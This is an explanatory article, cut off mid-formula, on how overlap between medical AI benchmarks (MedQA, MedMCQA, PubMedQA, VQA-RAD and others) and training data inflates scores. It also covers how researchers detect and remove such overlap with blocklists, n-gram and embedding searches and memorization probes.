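# Benchmark contamination in healthcare AI: how overlap with training data inflates test results, and how clean clinical test sets are built

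## How medical AI is tested, and what contamination does to a score

Benchmark contamination occurs when a test's items, their answers, or close copies of them appear in an AI model's training data. A contaminated model's score may partly measure memory. Inflation is the part of the score caused by contamination. The problem affects all kinds of AI, but it takes a particular form in healthcare, where many test questions come from exam-preparation websites and textbooks, many test images come from a few public archives, and one patient can appear in dozens of records. It affects language models that answer medical questions or summarize clinical notes, models that analyze scans and tissue slides, and medical devices that regulators clear based partly on test results.

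### Training, testing and one example question

A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it examples, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Its developers then train it on narrower material, such as sample questions with good answers. Image models learn similarly from labeled or captioned scans.

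A model with enough parameters can memorize some of its training examples, so high accuracy on those examples is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore measure performance on a held-out test set, which is data kept out of training. Most datasets have three parts: one for training, one (the validation or development set) for choosing between versions of a model, and one for measuring the final model's performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems.

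*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical test question. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture of it grows nothing. The options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. A doctor would reason that white cells mean inflammation, and that an ordinary bacterial infection would have grown in the culture, which leaves chlamydia. A scoring program compares the model's choice with the reference standard, which is the answer that counts as correct. The model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. A model whose training data included this question and its answer could choose the right answer without any of the reasoning and still get full credit.

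### The test sets that recur

That question comes from MedQA, probably the best-known medical benchmark. Its English part mixes mock questions with real ones from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practice in the US, though people often describe MedQA simply as a set of USMLE questions. Jin and colleagues scraped the English questions from three exam-preparation websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. They removed duplicates, shuffled the answer options, deleted one wrong option per question and split the questions at random. The best system they tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly.

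*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) did the same for India's postgraduate medical entrance exams, but took more care to prevent leakage. Exams repeat questions from year to year, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Pal and colleagues therefore split the questions by exam. Mock tests went into the training set, questions from one national exam (AIIMS PG) into the test set, and questions from another (NEET PG) into the development set. The public files omit the answers to the test questions, as Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) note in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* These steps protect against leakage when a model is trained on MedMCQA's own training set. They protect much less when a language model is trained on the web, because the questions came from open websites and books.

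*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) collects research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model gets the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe.

Three further benchmarks test visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about medical images. The oldest, VQA-RAD, comes from *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018). Fifteen clinical trainees wrote its questions about teaching images from MedPix, an open radiology archive. For *SLAKE*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) drew scans from three older public datasets and had physicians write new questions about them. For *PathVQA*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a program to turn the captions of pathology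 images into questions, then checked the results by hand.

| Benchmark | Year | Size | Origin of the items | Access | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2020 | 12,723 English questions (1,273 for testing), plus 48,374 in Chinese | Exam-preparation sites; official exams for Taiwan | Public download | Jin and colleagues |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 193,155 questions (6,150 for testing) | Indian entrance exams and mock tests | Public download, test answers withheld | Pal and colleagues |
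| PubMedQA | 2019 | 1,000 expert-labeled questions (500 for testing), 61,200 unlabeled, 211,300 machine-made | Titles and abstracts of research articles | Public download | Jin and colleagues |
| VQA-RAD | 2018 | 315 images, 3,515 questions | MedPix teaching cases | Open archive | Lau and colleagues |
| SLAKE | 2021 | 642 images, 14,028 questions in English and Chinese | Three public scan datasets | Public download | Liu and colleagues |
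| PathVQA | 2020 | 4,998 images, 32,799 questions | Two textbooks and an online image library | Public release | He and colleagues |

All six date from 2018 to 2022, years before the knowledge cutoff (the date when the main training data end) of any current leading model.

MIMIC is a family of hospital datasets that other people use to build benchmarks. Its data come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and its electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files of patients' notes, results, orders and diagnoses. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe the main dataset, which covers adults who came to the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2019. They removed names and other identifiers and shifted each patient's dates by a private offset. The version in their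 paper held 431,231 hospital admissions. *M3*, a paper on querying the data with language models, reports 546,028 admissions and about 364,600 people in the current release.

The free text is in a companion dataset, which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, according to PhysioNet, the platform that distributes MIMIC. Another companion dataset, MIMIC-CXR, contains 377,110 chest images, according to Brown University's *mimic iv* guide. The older MIMIC-III covers more than 40,000 patients up to 2012.

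Although MIMIC is described as "freely accessible", MIT requires researchers to complete a course in human-subjects research, obtain credentials from PhysioNet and sign a data use agreement before they can get the data. Under the guidelines that accompany *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2022), people should share anything derived from the data, including models, only under the same agreement. These rules make MIMIC harder to scrape than an exam website, but they have not reliably kept it out of training data.

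### Kinds of overlap

The simplest kind of overlap occurs when the training data contains the exact text or image of a test question. This inflates the score more when the answer appears beside the question, as it would on a study site that explains each solution. A question alone can make a model familiar with the wording but doesn't give it the answer. MedMCQA withholds its test answers for this reason. Its test set is still not sequestered data, which developers can be tested on but never see or download, because anyone can read the questions and look up the answers elsewhere.

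Near-duplicates are harder to catch. Jin and colleagues reordered and cut MedQA's answer options, so even the web page a question came from is only a near-duplicate of the benchmark item. A search for n-gram overlap, a shared run of *n* consecutive words, would still find the long case description, but short questions are easier to miss. Removing overlap, either from the training data or from the test before scoring, is called decontamination. To decontaminate MedMCQA, Pal and colleagues compared every pair of questions by Levenshtein distance (the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other) and dropped test and development questions with a similarity above 0.9. But a MedMCQA question averages about 13 words, so swapping one or two can be enough to bring the similarity below 0.9.

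A model's training data may also include the document from which a test item was made. PathVQA's answers come from textbook captions, and PubMedQA's come from the conclusions of abstracts that are free online. The best model in the PubMedQA paper was a version of BioBERT, a language model already trained on PubMed abstracts and full articles, so it had very probably processed many of the conclusions that the test hides. It still scored only 68.1%, compared with 78.0% for a single human and 55.2% for answering "yes" every time, so exposure to a source does not guarantee recall, at least in a model of that size.

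Two patient records can overlap without sharing a sentence, because they can describe the same person. PhysioNet's figures work out to nearly ten radiology reports per patient. A random split of those reports will put many patients in both the training and test sets, so a model can be tested on the same scar or implant it was trained on. A patient-level split prevents this by keeping all of a patient's records in the same set. Separate datasets can also overlap. MIMIC-III runs to 2012 and MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, so the same intensive-care patients can appear in both.

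In VQA-RAD, nearly every test image also appears in the training set. Lau and colleagues took one image per case, so each image comes from a different patient, but each image has about ten questions, and they picked individual questions at random for the test set. *BPI-MVQA* counts about 315 images in the training set and about 315 in the test set, which means that all of them are in both. Template-based rewordings of the test questions also seem to have stayed in the training set. For this reason, *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the official split with one that separates the images. SLAKE and PathVQA split by image from the start, which is better, although a training image and a test image can still come from the same patient.

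The loosest form of overlap occurs when the training and test data come from the same hospital. A model trained on notes from a Boston hospital and tested on other patients there benefits from familiar templates, abbreviations and scanners. Its score will probably be higher than it would be in another city, although this is not contamination in the strict sense because no test item has leaked.

### What contamination is not

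Scores can also be too high even when no test item enters the training data. Suppose a team builds twenty versions of a model, runs them all on MedQA's 1,273 test questions and reports the best score. If every version has a true accuracy of 90%, chance moves each result by about 0.8 points in either direction (one standard error), and the best of the twenty would be roughly 1.5 points too high if their errors were independent. Cleaning the training data doesn't fix this overfitting through repeated testing, but testing on new questions can reveal both overfitting and contamination. Answers can also leak separately if a model looks them up on the web during the test.

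It is also a mistake to count ordinary medical knowledge as contamination. Jin and colleagues assembled 18 English medical textbooks alongside MedQA, and two physicians judged that the books contained enough evidence to answer 88 of 100 sampled US questions. One of the books states that at least a third of men with a chlamydial infection of the urethra have no evident symptoms, and that these men generally have white cells in the urine. A model that has learned this can apply it to new patients. A useful criterion is whether what the model learned helps with a new case of the same disease or only with the one test item. PathVQA is a borderline case because the textbook sentence both teaches pathology and supplies the test answer.

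An uncontaminated test can still measure something other than medical knowledge. Griot and colleagues invented an organ, the Glianorex, and had two language models write textbooks and exam questions about it. No model could have learned about the organ in training, yet the models they tested averaged 64% on four-option questions, while two physicians scored 27% each, close to guessing. The tested models often relied on cues in the wording. Some of this may be because language models wrote the questions, but the result suggests that a surprising score is not always a sign of memorization.

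### The arithmetic of inflation

Call an item "seen" if it, its answer or a close copy was in the training data. If seen items would otherwise be as hard as the rest, then

measured score = clean score + (share of items seen) × (extra accuracy on seen items)

A model that would score 80% without contamination might have seen 30% of the test items in training and gain 10 percentage points of accuracy on those. It would then get 90% of the seen items and 80% of the others right, so its measured score would be 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 80 = 83%, which is inflated by 3 points. On MedQA's English test set, that means about 382 seen questions and 38 extra correct answers.

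Contamination inflates a score only if the model has both seen test material during training and retained some of it. Overlap between the training data and the test therefore shows that inflation is possible, but estimating the extra accuracy takes separate experiments.

Inflation matters most when it raises some models' scores more than others, because it can then change their ranking. Suppose model A has a clean score of 82% and model B has one of 80%, and both gain 10 points on items they saw in training. If A has seen 10% of the test and B has seen 60%, A scores 83% and B scores 86%, so the weaker model leads by three points. In this example, B overtakes A whenever its share of seen items is more than 20 percentage points higher than A's.

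Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a measured score limits how low the clean score can be, but that limit depends heavily on the share of the test the model has seen. Suppose a model scores 96% and got every seen item right. If it had seen 30% of the test, its clean score would be about 94%. If it had seen 80%, its clean score would be 80%, and its real error rate would be five times the measured rate.

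### Why this matters in medicine

Scores that high are now routine. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks by Gong, Bang and colleagues, cites 96% on MedQA for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. Gong and colleagues also observe that clinicians and hospital administrators immediately understand a phrase like "passing USMLE," which is why the phrase works as an argument for clinical use. In their review, leading models score 84–90% on exam-style tests and 45–69% on tests closer to practice. This gap shows that a high exam score is not enough to establish that a model will perform well in practice. It cannot be used to estimate contamination, because the tests differ in difficulty as well as in how much of their content models saw in training.

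Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) judge in *Medmarks* that the older suite of medical question sets that includes MedQA is mostly saturated, meaning that the leading models have little left to gain on it. The differences between those models are then small, and a three-point inflation can be larger than the lead a developer advertises.

People outside the company that built a model usually don't know what share of the test items it saw in training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine*, reviewed studies that tested models on licensing exams in that field and could not publicly obtain the complete training data for any model, general or specialized. Without the data, outsiders have to rely on memorization probes, which test whether a model behaves as if it had seen an item before.

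## Tracing overlap when the training data can be inspected

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it directly for test items. Researchers usually start with the steps that take the least effort. They list the sources of the training data and test items, block the documents that the test's makers drew on, and search for shared runs of words. They then look for close paraphrases and read the flagged pairs. Finally, they remove the real overlap and score the model again.

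### Listing the sources on both sides

A list of training data sources shows which kinds of overlap to expect. Medical test items can enter training data in several ways, including through copies of exam questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes MedBullets, a newer benchmark, as 308 practice questions in the style of the later USMLE exams that the Medbullets question bank first posted on Twitter/X between April 2022 and December 2023. The Medbullets website also supplied part of MedQA, so training data that includes one of these benchmarks may include some of the other.

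PubMedQA's items come from PubMed abstracts, and most collections of medical training text include PubMed. Textbook cases are harder to trace. Park and colleagues found that ChatGPT did much better than emergency physicians on written questions from a 2018 book, *100 Cases in Emergency Medicine and Critical Care*. Acar objected in a 2025 letter, *Data Contamination in AI Evaluation*, that ChatGPT had probably trained on the book, while the physicians were reading the questions for the first time. That is plausible, but only OpenAI could check whether the book was in the training data.

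Benchmarks also share items with each other, and sometimes repeat their own. *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection* (2026) found four question texts from MedExpQA, a set of medical exam questions, in both the training pool and the test set.

The list should include any training data that the base model's developer has disclosed. Google's technical report on MedGemma, its family of open medical models, states that later training stages used the training splits of MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MedExpQA and AfriMed-QA. *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection* took its MedMCQA and PubMedQA test sets from those training splits, so MedGemma may already have trained on them. Disclosures like this reveal overlap without a text search. For image benchmarks, the list starts with PMC-OA, which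 *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) calls the dominant open collection of medical images.

### Document numbers and shared words

Every PubMed article has an identification number (PMID), and most have a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers use. If a benchmark lists the articles behind its questions, a program can use these identifiers to remove those articles from the training data, regardless of how they are worded. This won't catch a blog post or a review that repeats an article's conclusion, and it doesn't help with exam questions, which have no such identifiers.

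The next step is to search for n-gram overlap. A program puts the test items and training documents into the same form, for example by converting everything to lower case. It then indexes every run of *n* consecutive words in each test item and checks each training document for matches. A 100-word case description contains 88 runs of 13 words, and someone would have to change at least seven well-spaced words to hide a copy from a search for 13-word matches.

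A typical MedMCQA question is about 13 words long, so a rule that looks for matching runs of 13 words can check only one run. It can't check a shorter question at all unless the program joins the answer options to the question. Looking for shorter runs would help, but it would also match stock phrases. For example, "A 45-year-old man comes to the physician because of" is nine words long and could open many unrelated exam questions.

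In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a graded rule. They take a 50-character piece starting at each word of an item and calculate what share of these pieces occur anywhere in the training text. They call the item clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious if it is in between. Because rules differ this much, *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that overlap rates are not directly comparable between studies that use different run lengths and text clean-up.

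A common refinement to overlap searches can make them miss test questions from medical benchmarks. *MixtureVitae* (2025) builds its index from the 13-word runs in a benchmark's test split, leaving out any that also occur in the benchmark's own training split. A question that MedExpQA repeats in both splits would be missing from such an index, so the search could not find it.

Word matching also misses translations. Developers increasingly train on machine-translated text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training set in 36 languages, warns that overlap searches can miss translated test items, which can still inflate scores.

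### Close paraphrases

To find paraphrases, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists align as vectors, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction. For each test item, a program retrieves the training texts with the highest similarity, and a person or a language model judges whether they contain the same problem.

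The best evidence on how much word matching misses comes from programming tests. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for duplicates of benchmark problems. They embedded all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They then ran several developers' published filters on the confirmed duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% for one programming benchmark and 0.6% for another.

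The figure for medicine is unknown and may well be better, because someone who copies a clinical case will usually keep the age, the lab values and the answer options, whereas the same short program can be written in many ways. But question banks contain many different cases that test the same fact, and an embedding search will find those too, although they are legitimate study material.

There is no universal similarity cutoff. In the programming data, true duplicates made up 60–85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 and almost none of those at the low end of the range. For a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, the highest similarity to anything in the corpus was only about 0.4. Another embedding model would give different similarities. The judge also makes mistakes. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked theirs against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand, it wrongly accepted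 at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed up to 30% of the pairs in which the two problems only partly overlapped.

### Reading the matches, removing them and rescoring

Someone has to read the flagged pairs, because medical writing is full of fixed phrases that can trigger false matches. *MedLLM* (2026), which describes a small open medical model, used a 20-word rule and flagged 22 of roughly 1.2 million chunks of training text. The model's developers read the flagged chunks and found only standard biomedical phrasing and no test items.

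*MedLLM* used training text chosen for its similarity to benchmark questions, which could bring in answers without copying a single sentence. Its developers argue that this didn't happen, because the model's scores on MedQA and MedMCQA stayed close to chance while its score on PubMedQA, which supplies a passage to read, improved. That argument is reasonable for a model with under a billion parameters, but a larger model could retain more from the same text.

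If the model hasn't been trained yet, removing the overlap from the training data is better than removing it from the test. After training, researchers can only drop the affected test items, which doesn't undo the training. *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection* cut its MedExpQA test set from 125 questions to 121 this way, but all 36 of the training selections it evaluated had already included at least one repeated question.

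When a model is rescored without the overlapping items, other models should also be rescored on the same remaining items, because the removed ones may be easier or harder than the rest. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) is a good example from general benchmarks. It scanned its training corpora under several published overlap rules, removed 163 flagged test items, and recalculated the gap between two models that differed only in how their training data had been filtered. The gap went from 2.05 to 2.10 points, so the overlap didn't explain it.

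### Three medical checks from 2026

In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of two general models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.1-8B, on medical articles. Their pool held about 30 million documents from PubMed and PubMed Central, the free archive of full articles. They first removed 298,142 documents (0.99% of the pool) whose PMID or DOI appeared in the source lists of PubMedQA or BioASQ, another benchmark that uses PubMed articles. They then removed another 412,905 (1.37%) that shared 13 consecutive words with a test item's question, context or answer.

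The word search found more documents than the blocklist did, even though it ran only on what the blocklist had left. Some of these documents may quote the blocked articles, but many probably just share a stock sentence about methods or statistics. Removing those by mistake does little harm in a pool this large. A last filter removed 96,318 near-duplicates, but it compared training documents with one another, so it mainly reduced repetition. The total of 2.68% therefore should not be read as a contamination rate.

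Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (*MedPsy*, 2026) built two small medical models on Alibaba's Qwen3. They used only the public training splits of medical benchmarks, but their audit still found MedQA training questions in the MedXpertQA test and MedMCQA training questions in the AfriMedQA test. They removed every test item that string matching found in their training data and rescored six models. The three columns on the right show how many points three of the models gained or lost.

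| Benchmark | Test items | Removed | Share removed | MedPsy-4B | Qwen3-4B, its base model | MedGemma-1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Health | 1,089 | 125 | 11.48% | −1.11 | −1.61 | −2.91 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 17 | 0.69% | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| AfriMedQA | 3,910 | 10 | 0.26% | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3 | 0.24% | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| MMLU-Pro Health | 818 | 1 | 0.12% | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
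| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 1 | 0.02% | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 14,223 | 157 | 1.10% | −0.18 | −0.26 | −0.46 |

Vitabile and colleagues call the effect negligible, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same. But the average doesn't show that 125 of the 157 removed items came from MMLU-Health, which consists of six medical and biological subjects from a general exam benchmark. MedPsy's first training corpus started partly from synthetic questions in categories such as "college medicine" and "professional medicine". These are also the names of MMLU subjects, so the synthetic questions are a plausible source of the overlap.

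All six models scored lower on MMLU-Health once the overlapping questions were removed, including the four that never trained on MedPsy's data. Either the removed questions were easier than the rest, or the other models had also seen them somewhere. A rough calculation that pools the six subjects puts MedGemma-1.5-4B at about 90% on the removed questions and 65% on the others. If the overlap had raised MedPsy-4B's score, it should have lost more points than its base model, Qwen3-4B, but it lost fewer. This is only weak evidence against inflation, because by the same rough calculation Qwen3-4B already got about 98% of the removed questions right, so further training on them could hardly have raised the score.

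*From Small to Large* (2026) explains that the official MedMCQA test set can only be scored through a leaderboard. The 4,183 in the MedMCQA row is the size of the development set, whose answers are public, so a score on these questions doesn't have the protection of withheld answers.

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical question-answering agent on top of Qwen2.5-7B. They compared its fine-tuning examples with the test questions by 8-word overlap and found rates of 0.08% for MedMCQA, 0.12% for MedQA, 0.18% for the medical part of MMLU and 0.24% for PubMedQA. They also found 12 pairs of training and test items with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Eight pairs shared only generic phrasing such as "45-year-old male presents with". The researchers removed the training items in the other four, and the results did not change. Physicians also wrote 100 new questions on 2025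 guideline updates. The agent answered 73.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 75.12% on the four benchmarks.

### What "negligible" covers

Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination is negligible and that the new questions rule out inflation through memorization. The evidence is weaker than that.

They call overlap below 0.3% negligible, but the source they cite is a paper on getting language models to add citations to their answers, which is an odd source for a contamination limit. The 0.24% rate for PubMedQA also probably counts matching runs of words, since 0.24% of its 500 test questions would be 1.2 questions. If 0.24% of the questions were copies, they could raise the score by at most 0.24 points, which would be negligible. A rate based on runs of words doesn't limit the inflation in this way, because it could come from one or two complete copies or from stock phrases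 scattered over many questions.

The 100 new questions are the best part of the check because they test for memorization from any source. But the sample is small. A score of 73% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 64% to 82%. This result is consistent with inflation of several points or none. The new questions may also differ in difficulty from the old ones. Scores on the existing benchmarks ranged from 68% on MedMCQA to 81% on MMLU.

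The agent can also search PubMed abstracts while it answers. PubMedQA's hidden conclusions are in those abstracts, so the agent may find the abstract that a question came from. Searching the training data would not reveal this.

The largest gap in all three studies is that the researchers checked only the text they added, not the base model's pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues added up to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had already trained on about 15 trillion, so their filters covered less than a thousandth of the text used to train the final model. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have the same problem, because Alibaba has not published their training data.

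A clean fine-tuning set can still support a claim about improvement. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.6% on MedQA before the medical training and 65.5% after it. The filters make it unlikely that copied test questions in the added articles caused the 4.9-point gain, but they don't measure how much of the original 60.6% came from memorization. Zhao and colleagues also gave every competing selection method the same filtered pool, so their comparison between methods is more reliable than any of the absolute scores.

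String matching can also miss contamination that comes through synthetic training data. MedPsy trained on worked answers written by a much larger model, Baichuan-M3-235B. If the larger model had memorized test questions, its answers could have included the same material in different wording.

### Searching a whole training corpus

A fuller check needs a base model with public pretraining data and a way to search all of it. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) came close to this in *Diagnosing our datasets*, a study of where language models learn clinical shorthand. They searched three open corpora, Dolma, C4 and RedPajama, using WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"), a system that counts and retrieves documents containing given terms.

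One of their tests was CASI, a set of de-identified snippets from clinical notes in which a model must expand an abbreviation. To check that CASI wasn't in the training data, they searched Dolma and C4 for ten randomly chosen sentences and found no matches. This makes a complete copy in either corpus unlikely, but ten sentences are too few to rule out a partial leak. If a fifth of the snippets were in a corpus, ten random picks would miss all of them about one time in nine. The search would also miss any copy with altered wording.

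Word counts by Jia and colleagues happen to give better evidence about whether training corpora contain MIMIC's notes. "AVSS" ("afebrile, vital signs stable") occurs 10,766 times in MIMIC-IV's discharge notes. They estimate that only 12 documents in Dolma use it in this sense, and none in C4 or RedPajama. A copy of the notes would have added thousands of uses, so these corpora very probably don't contain them in bulk. The same method could screen for other hospital datasets if their notes contain shorthand that is common in the hospital but rare on the web.

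The study also shows that raw counts are not enough, because an abbreviation like "CA" can mean cancer or California. The researchers therefore sampled up to 500 documents per term and had GPT-4o judge which ones used the clinical meaning. Research publications were the largest group of relevant documents, but for the typical abbreviation they made up less than half. The rest included patient forums, blogs, commercial health sites and medical dictionaries, so a blocklist of PubMed IDs would catch only some of them. This kind of tracing also requires a working search index, and the RedPajama index went offline during the study.

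Searching training data at full scale is now practical, at least for exact copies. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text, including a large training corpus and three months of Common Crawl, the public web archive used to train most language models. Indexing took 50 days on a single server and would take 19 hours on 75 servers. Most searches of the finished index take seconds. They looked up 24 widely used benchmarks and found non-trivial contamination in 12. Most of the matching questions appeared together with the correct answer. It would be feasible to look up every MedQA test question in such an index, rather than a sample of ten.

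Detecting paraphrased test questions still takes a lot of computing power. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes of data, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. They also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. Olmo 3's developers had a decontamination procedure and reported results on that benchmark; they have since fixed the error. A thorough check therefore has to cover every dataset from every stage of training, including the small ones.

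Developers can search their own models' training data for benchmark overlap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports a search of all the training data for 8-word matches with 208 benchmarks. At most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data matched, but the developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. The clean-up does not protect a hospital that tests these models on any other benchmark, and even for the 18, the search would have missed paraphrases and translations.

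When the training corpus is closed, researchers can search the open web instead. *BenchMarker* (2026) looks up each multiple-choice question with a search engine, on the assumption that a question available online is probably in at least one model's training data. On its validation set, this method identified contaminated questions more accurately than exact matching in open corpora, partly because a search engine also returns near matches. A hit shows that a model could have seen the question, but not that any particular model did.

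## Probing a model whose training data are secret

When only the developer can search a model's training data, outside testers use memorization probes. Some probes need only the text a model generates, but others need the probabilities it assigns to each word, which many commercial services don't return in full. For images, researchers can also search a public archive that developers commonly train on, without running the model.

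### Completing the second half of a question

Nori, King and colleagues (2023) introduced a probe called MELD (memorization effects Levenshtein detector) in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. The tester cuts a question in half and asks the model to continue the first half. A program then compares the continuation with the real second half by Levenshtein distance. One common way to turn that distance into a similarity ratio is

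similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

A continuation that needs 10 edits to match a 200-character passage has a similarity of 95%. A model with medical knowledge might well continue the MedQA question about the man who had been to Cancun with a urine test, but it would be very unlikely to write the same findings in the same words unless the question was in its training data. Related probes test whether a model can rebuild a question from its answer choices, or check for traces of MIMIC's reports.

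Nori and colleagues had good reason to check GPT-4 for memorization. It scored about 87% on two sets of official USMLE practice material, compared with 54% and 59% for GPT-3.5. The version they tested couldn't process images, but it still correctly answered 70–80% of the questions that referred to a picture. The text of such questions often contains enough information to answer them, so memorization isn't the only possible explanation. One question mentions a photograph of a man's esophagus, but his ten years of heartburn after late or spicy meals already point to acid reflux. MELD found no evidence that GPT-4 had memorized the questions. The follow-up paper, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), adds that such probes cannot guarantee that a model has never seen the data.

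Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, ran MELD on a wider range of models and on eight medical question sets. OpenAI's models had a median similarity of 20–25%, which is probably close to the floor, because any two English passages share many letters and short words. Several open models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B) scored much higher, with similarities of 60–90% on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Some models reproduced question texts with over 95% of the characters correct. Shao and colleagues therefore used only OpenAI models for their main comparisons.

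The near-exact reproductions are strong evidence of memorization, but the closed models' low similarity scores are much weaker evidence that their training data excluded the test questions. A company can train a model not to recite text, and a chat model may comment on half a question instead of continuing it. Either would lower the score even if the training data included the test questions.

A model can also score in the middle of the range without having seen the question in training. Shao and colleagues read high-scoring cases from MedMCQA and MedExQA and attributed some of them to standard medical terminology. MedMCQA's questions are so short that a stock phrase can fill most of the hidden half.

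*MedicalAgentsBench* consists of 862 hard questions from the eight sets. Their similarities were 20–40%, lower than those of the full sets, and Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the hard questions are safer for comparing models. That is plausible, but the lower similarities may partly result from how they chose the questions. They kept only questions that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly, which would usually exclude a question that many models had memorized with its answer. The filter also explains why GPT-4o fell from 88.2% on all of MedQA to 32.2% on the hard MedQA questions, so this drop can't be used to estimate inflation.

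He, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a completion probe on *MedFact*, a benchmark of 2,116 Chinese medical texts in which models look for factual errors. They gave nine models the first half of each text and compared the models' completions with the real second half using ROUGE-1 F1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. No model scored above 0.155, and the researchers concluded that current models have largely not seen the texts.

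This probe could easily have missed memorized texts. While building the benchmark, He and colleagues had language models paraphrase every text, so a model that had memorized an original could reproduce it perfectly and still get a low score. The score also depends on how a model responds. Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored 0.133 in its standard mode and 0.082 in its thinking mode, although its training data were presumably the same. Running the probe on texts that the models had certainly seen would have helped show what score memorization produces.

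The better argument for *MedFact* is that most of its texts come from a company's unpublished medical encyclopedia, which keeps them out of most developers' reach. But XiaoYi, the model that located the errors best, comes from the company where He and colleagues built the benchmark. There is no sign that XiaoYi trained on these texts, but its developer is the only company in the comparison that clearly had access to them.

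### The order test

If a benchmark file lists its items in an arbitrary order, a model that has never processed the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned that item 51 comes after item 50. Oren, Meister and colleagues built a statistical test on this idea in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023).

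A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-likelihood of the whole text. The tester joins the items in their published order, computes the log-likelihood, and repeats this for *N* random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + *N*)

If four of 10,000 shuffles are at least as likely as the original order, then p = 5/10,001, or about 0.0005. A model that was not trained on the file would produce a p-value this low about once in 2,000 tests. This rate holds only if the items are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A file that groups similar questions together breaks this condition.

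Oren and colleagues could detect when models with 1.4 billion parameters had been trained on a test set of only 1,000 examples, even if the set appeared only a few times in the training data. They also tested four popular public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

The test can't detect contamination if the model trained on the items in a different order. Developers usually shuffle their examples before fine-tuning. A model could also have learned MedQA's questions from the exam-preparation websites, where they don't appear in MedQA's order.

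### Likelihood scores for single items

The order test gives one result for a whole file. Other probes try to tell whether a model has seen a particular item. The likelihood of the item isn't enough by itself, because a model also finds simple or conventional text likely when it is new. Min-K%++ corrects for this by comparing each token with the alternatives that the model considered:

z = (log p − μ) / σ

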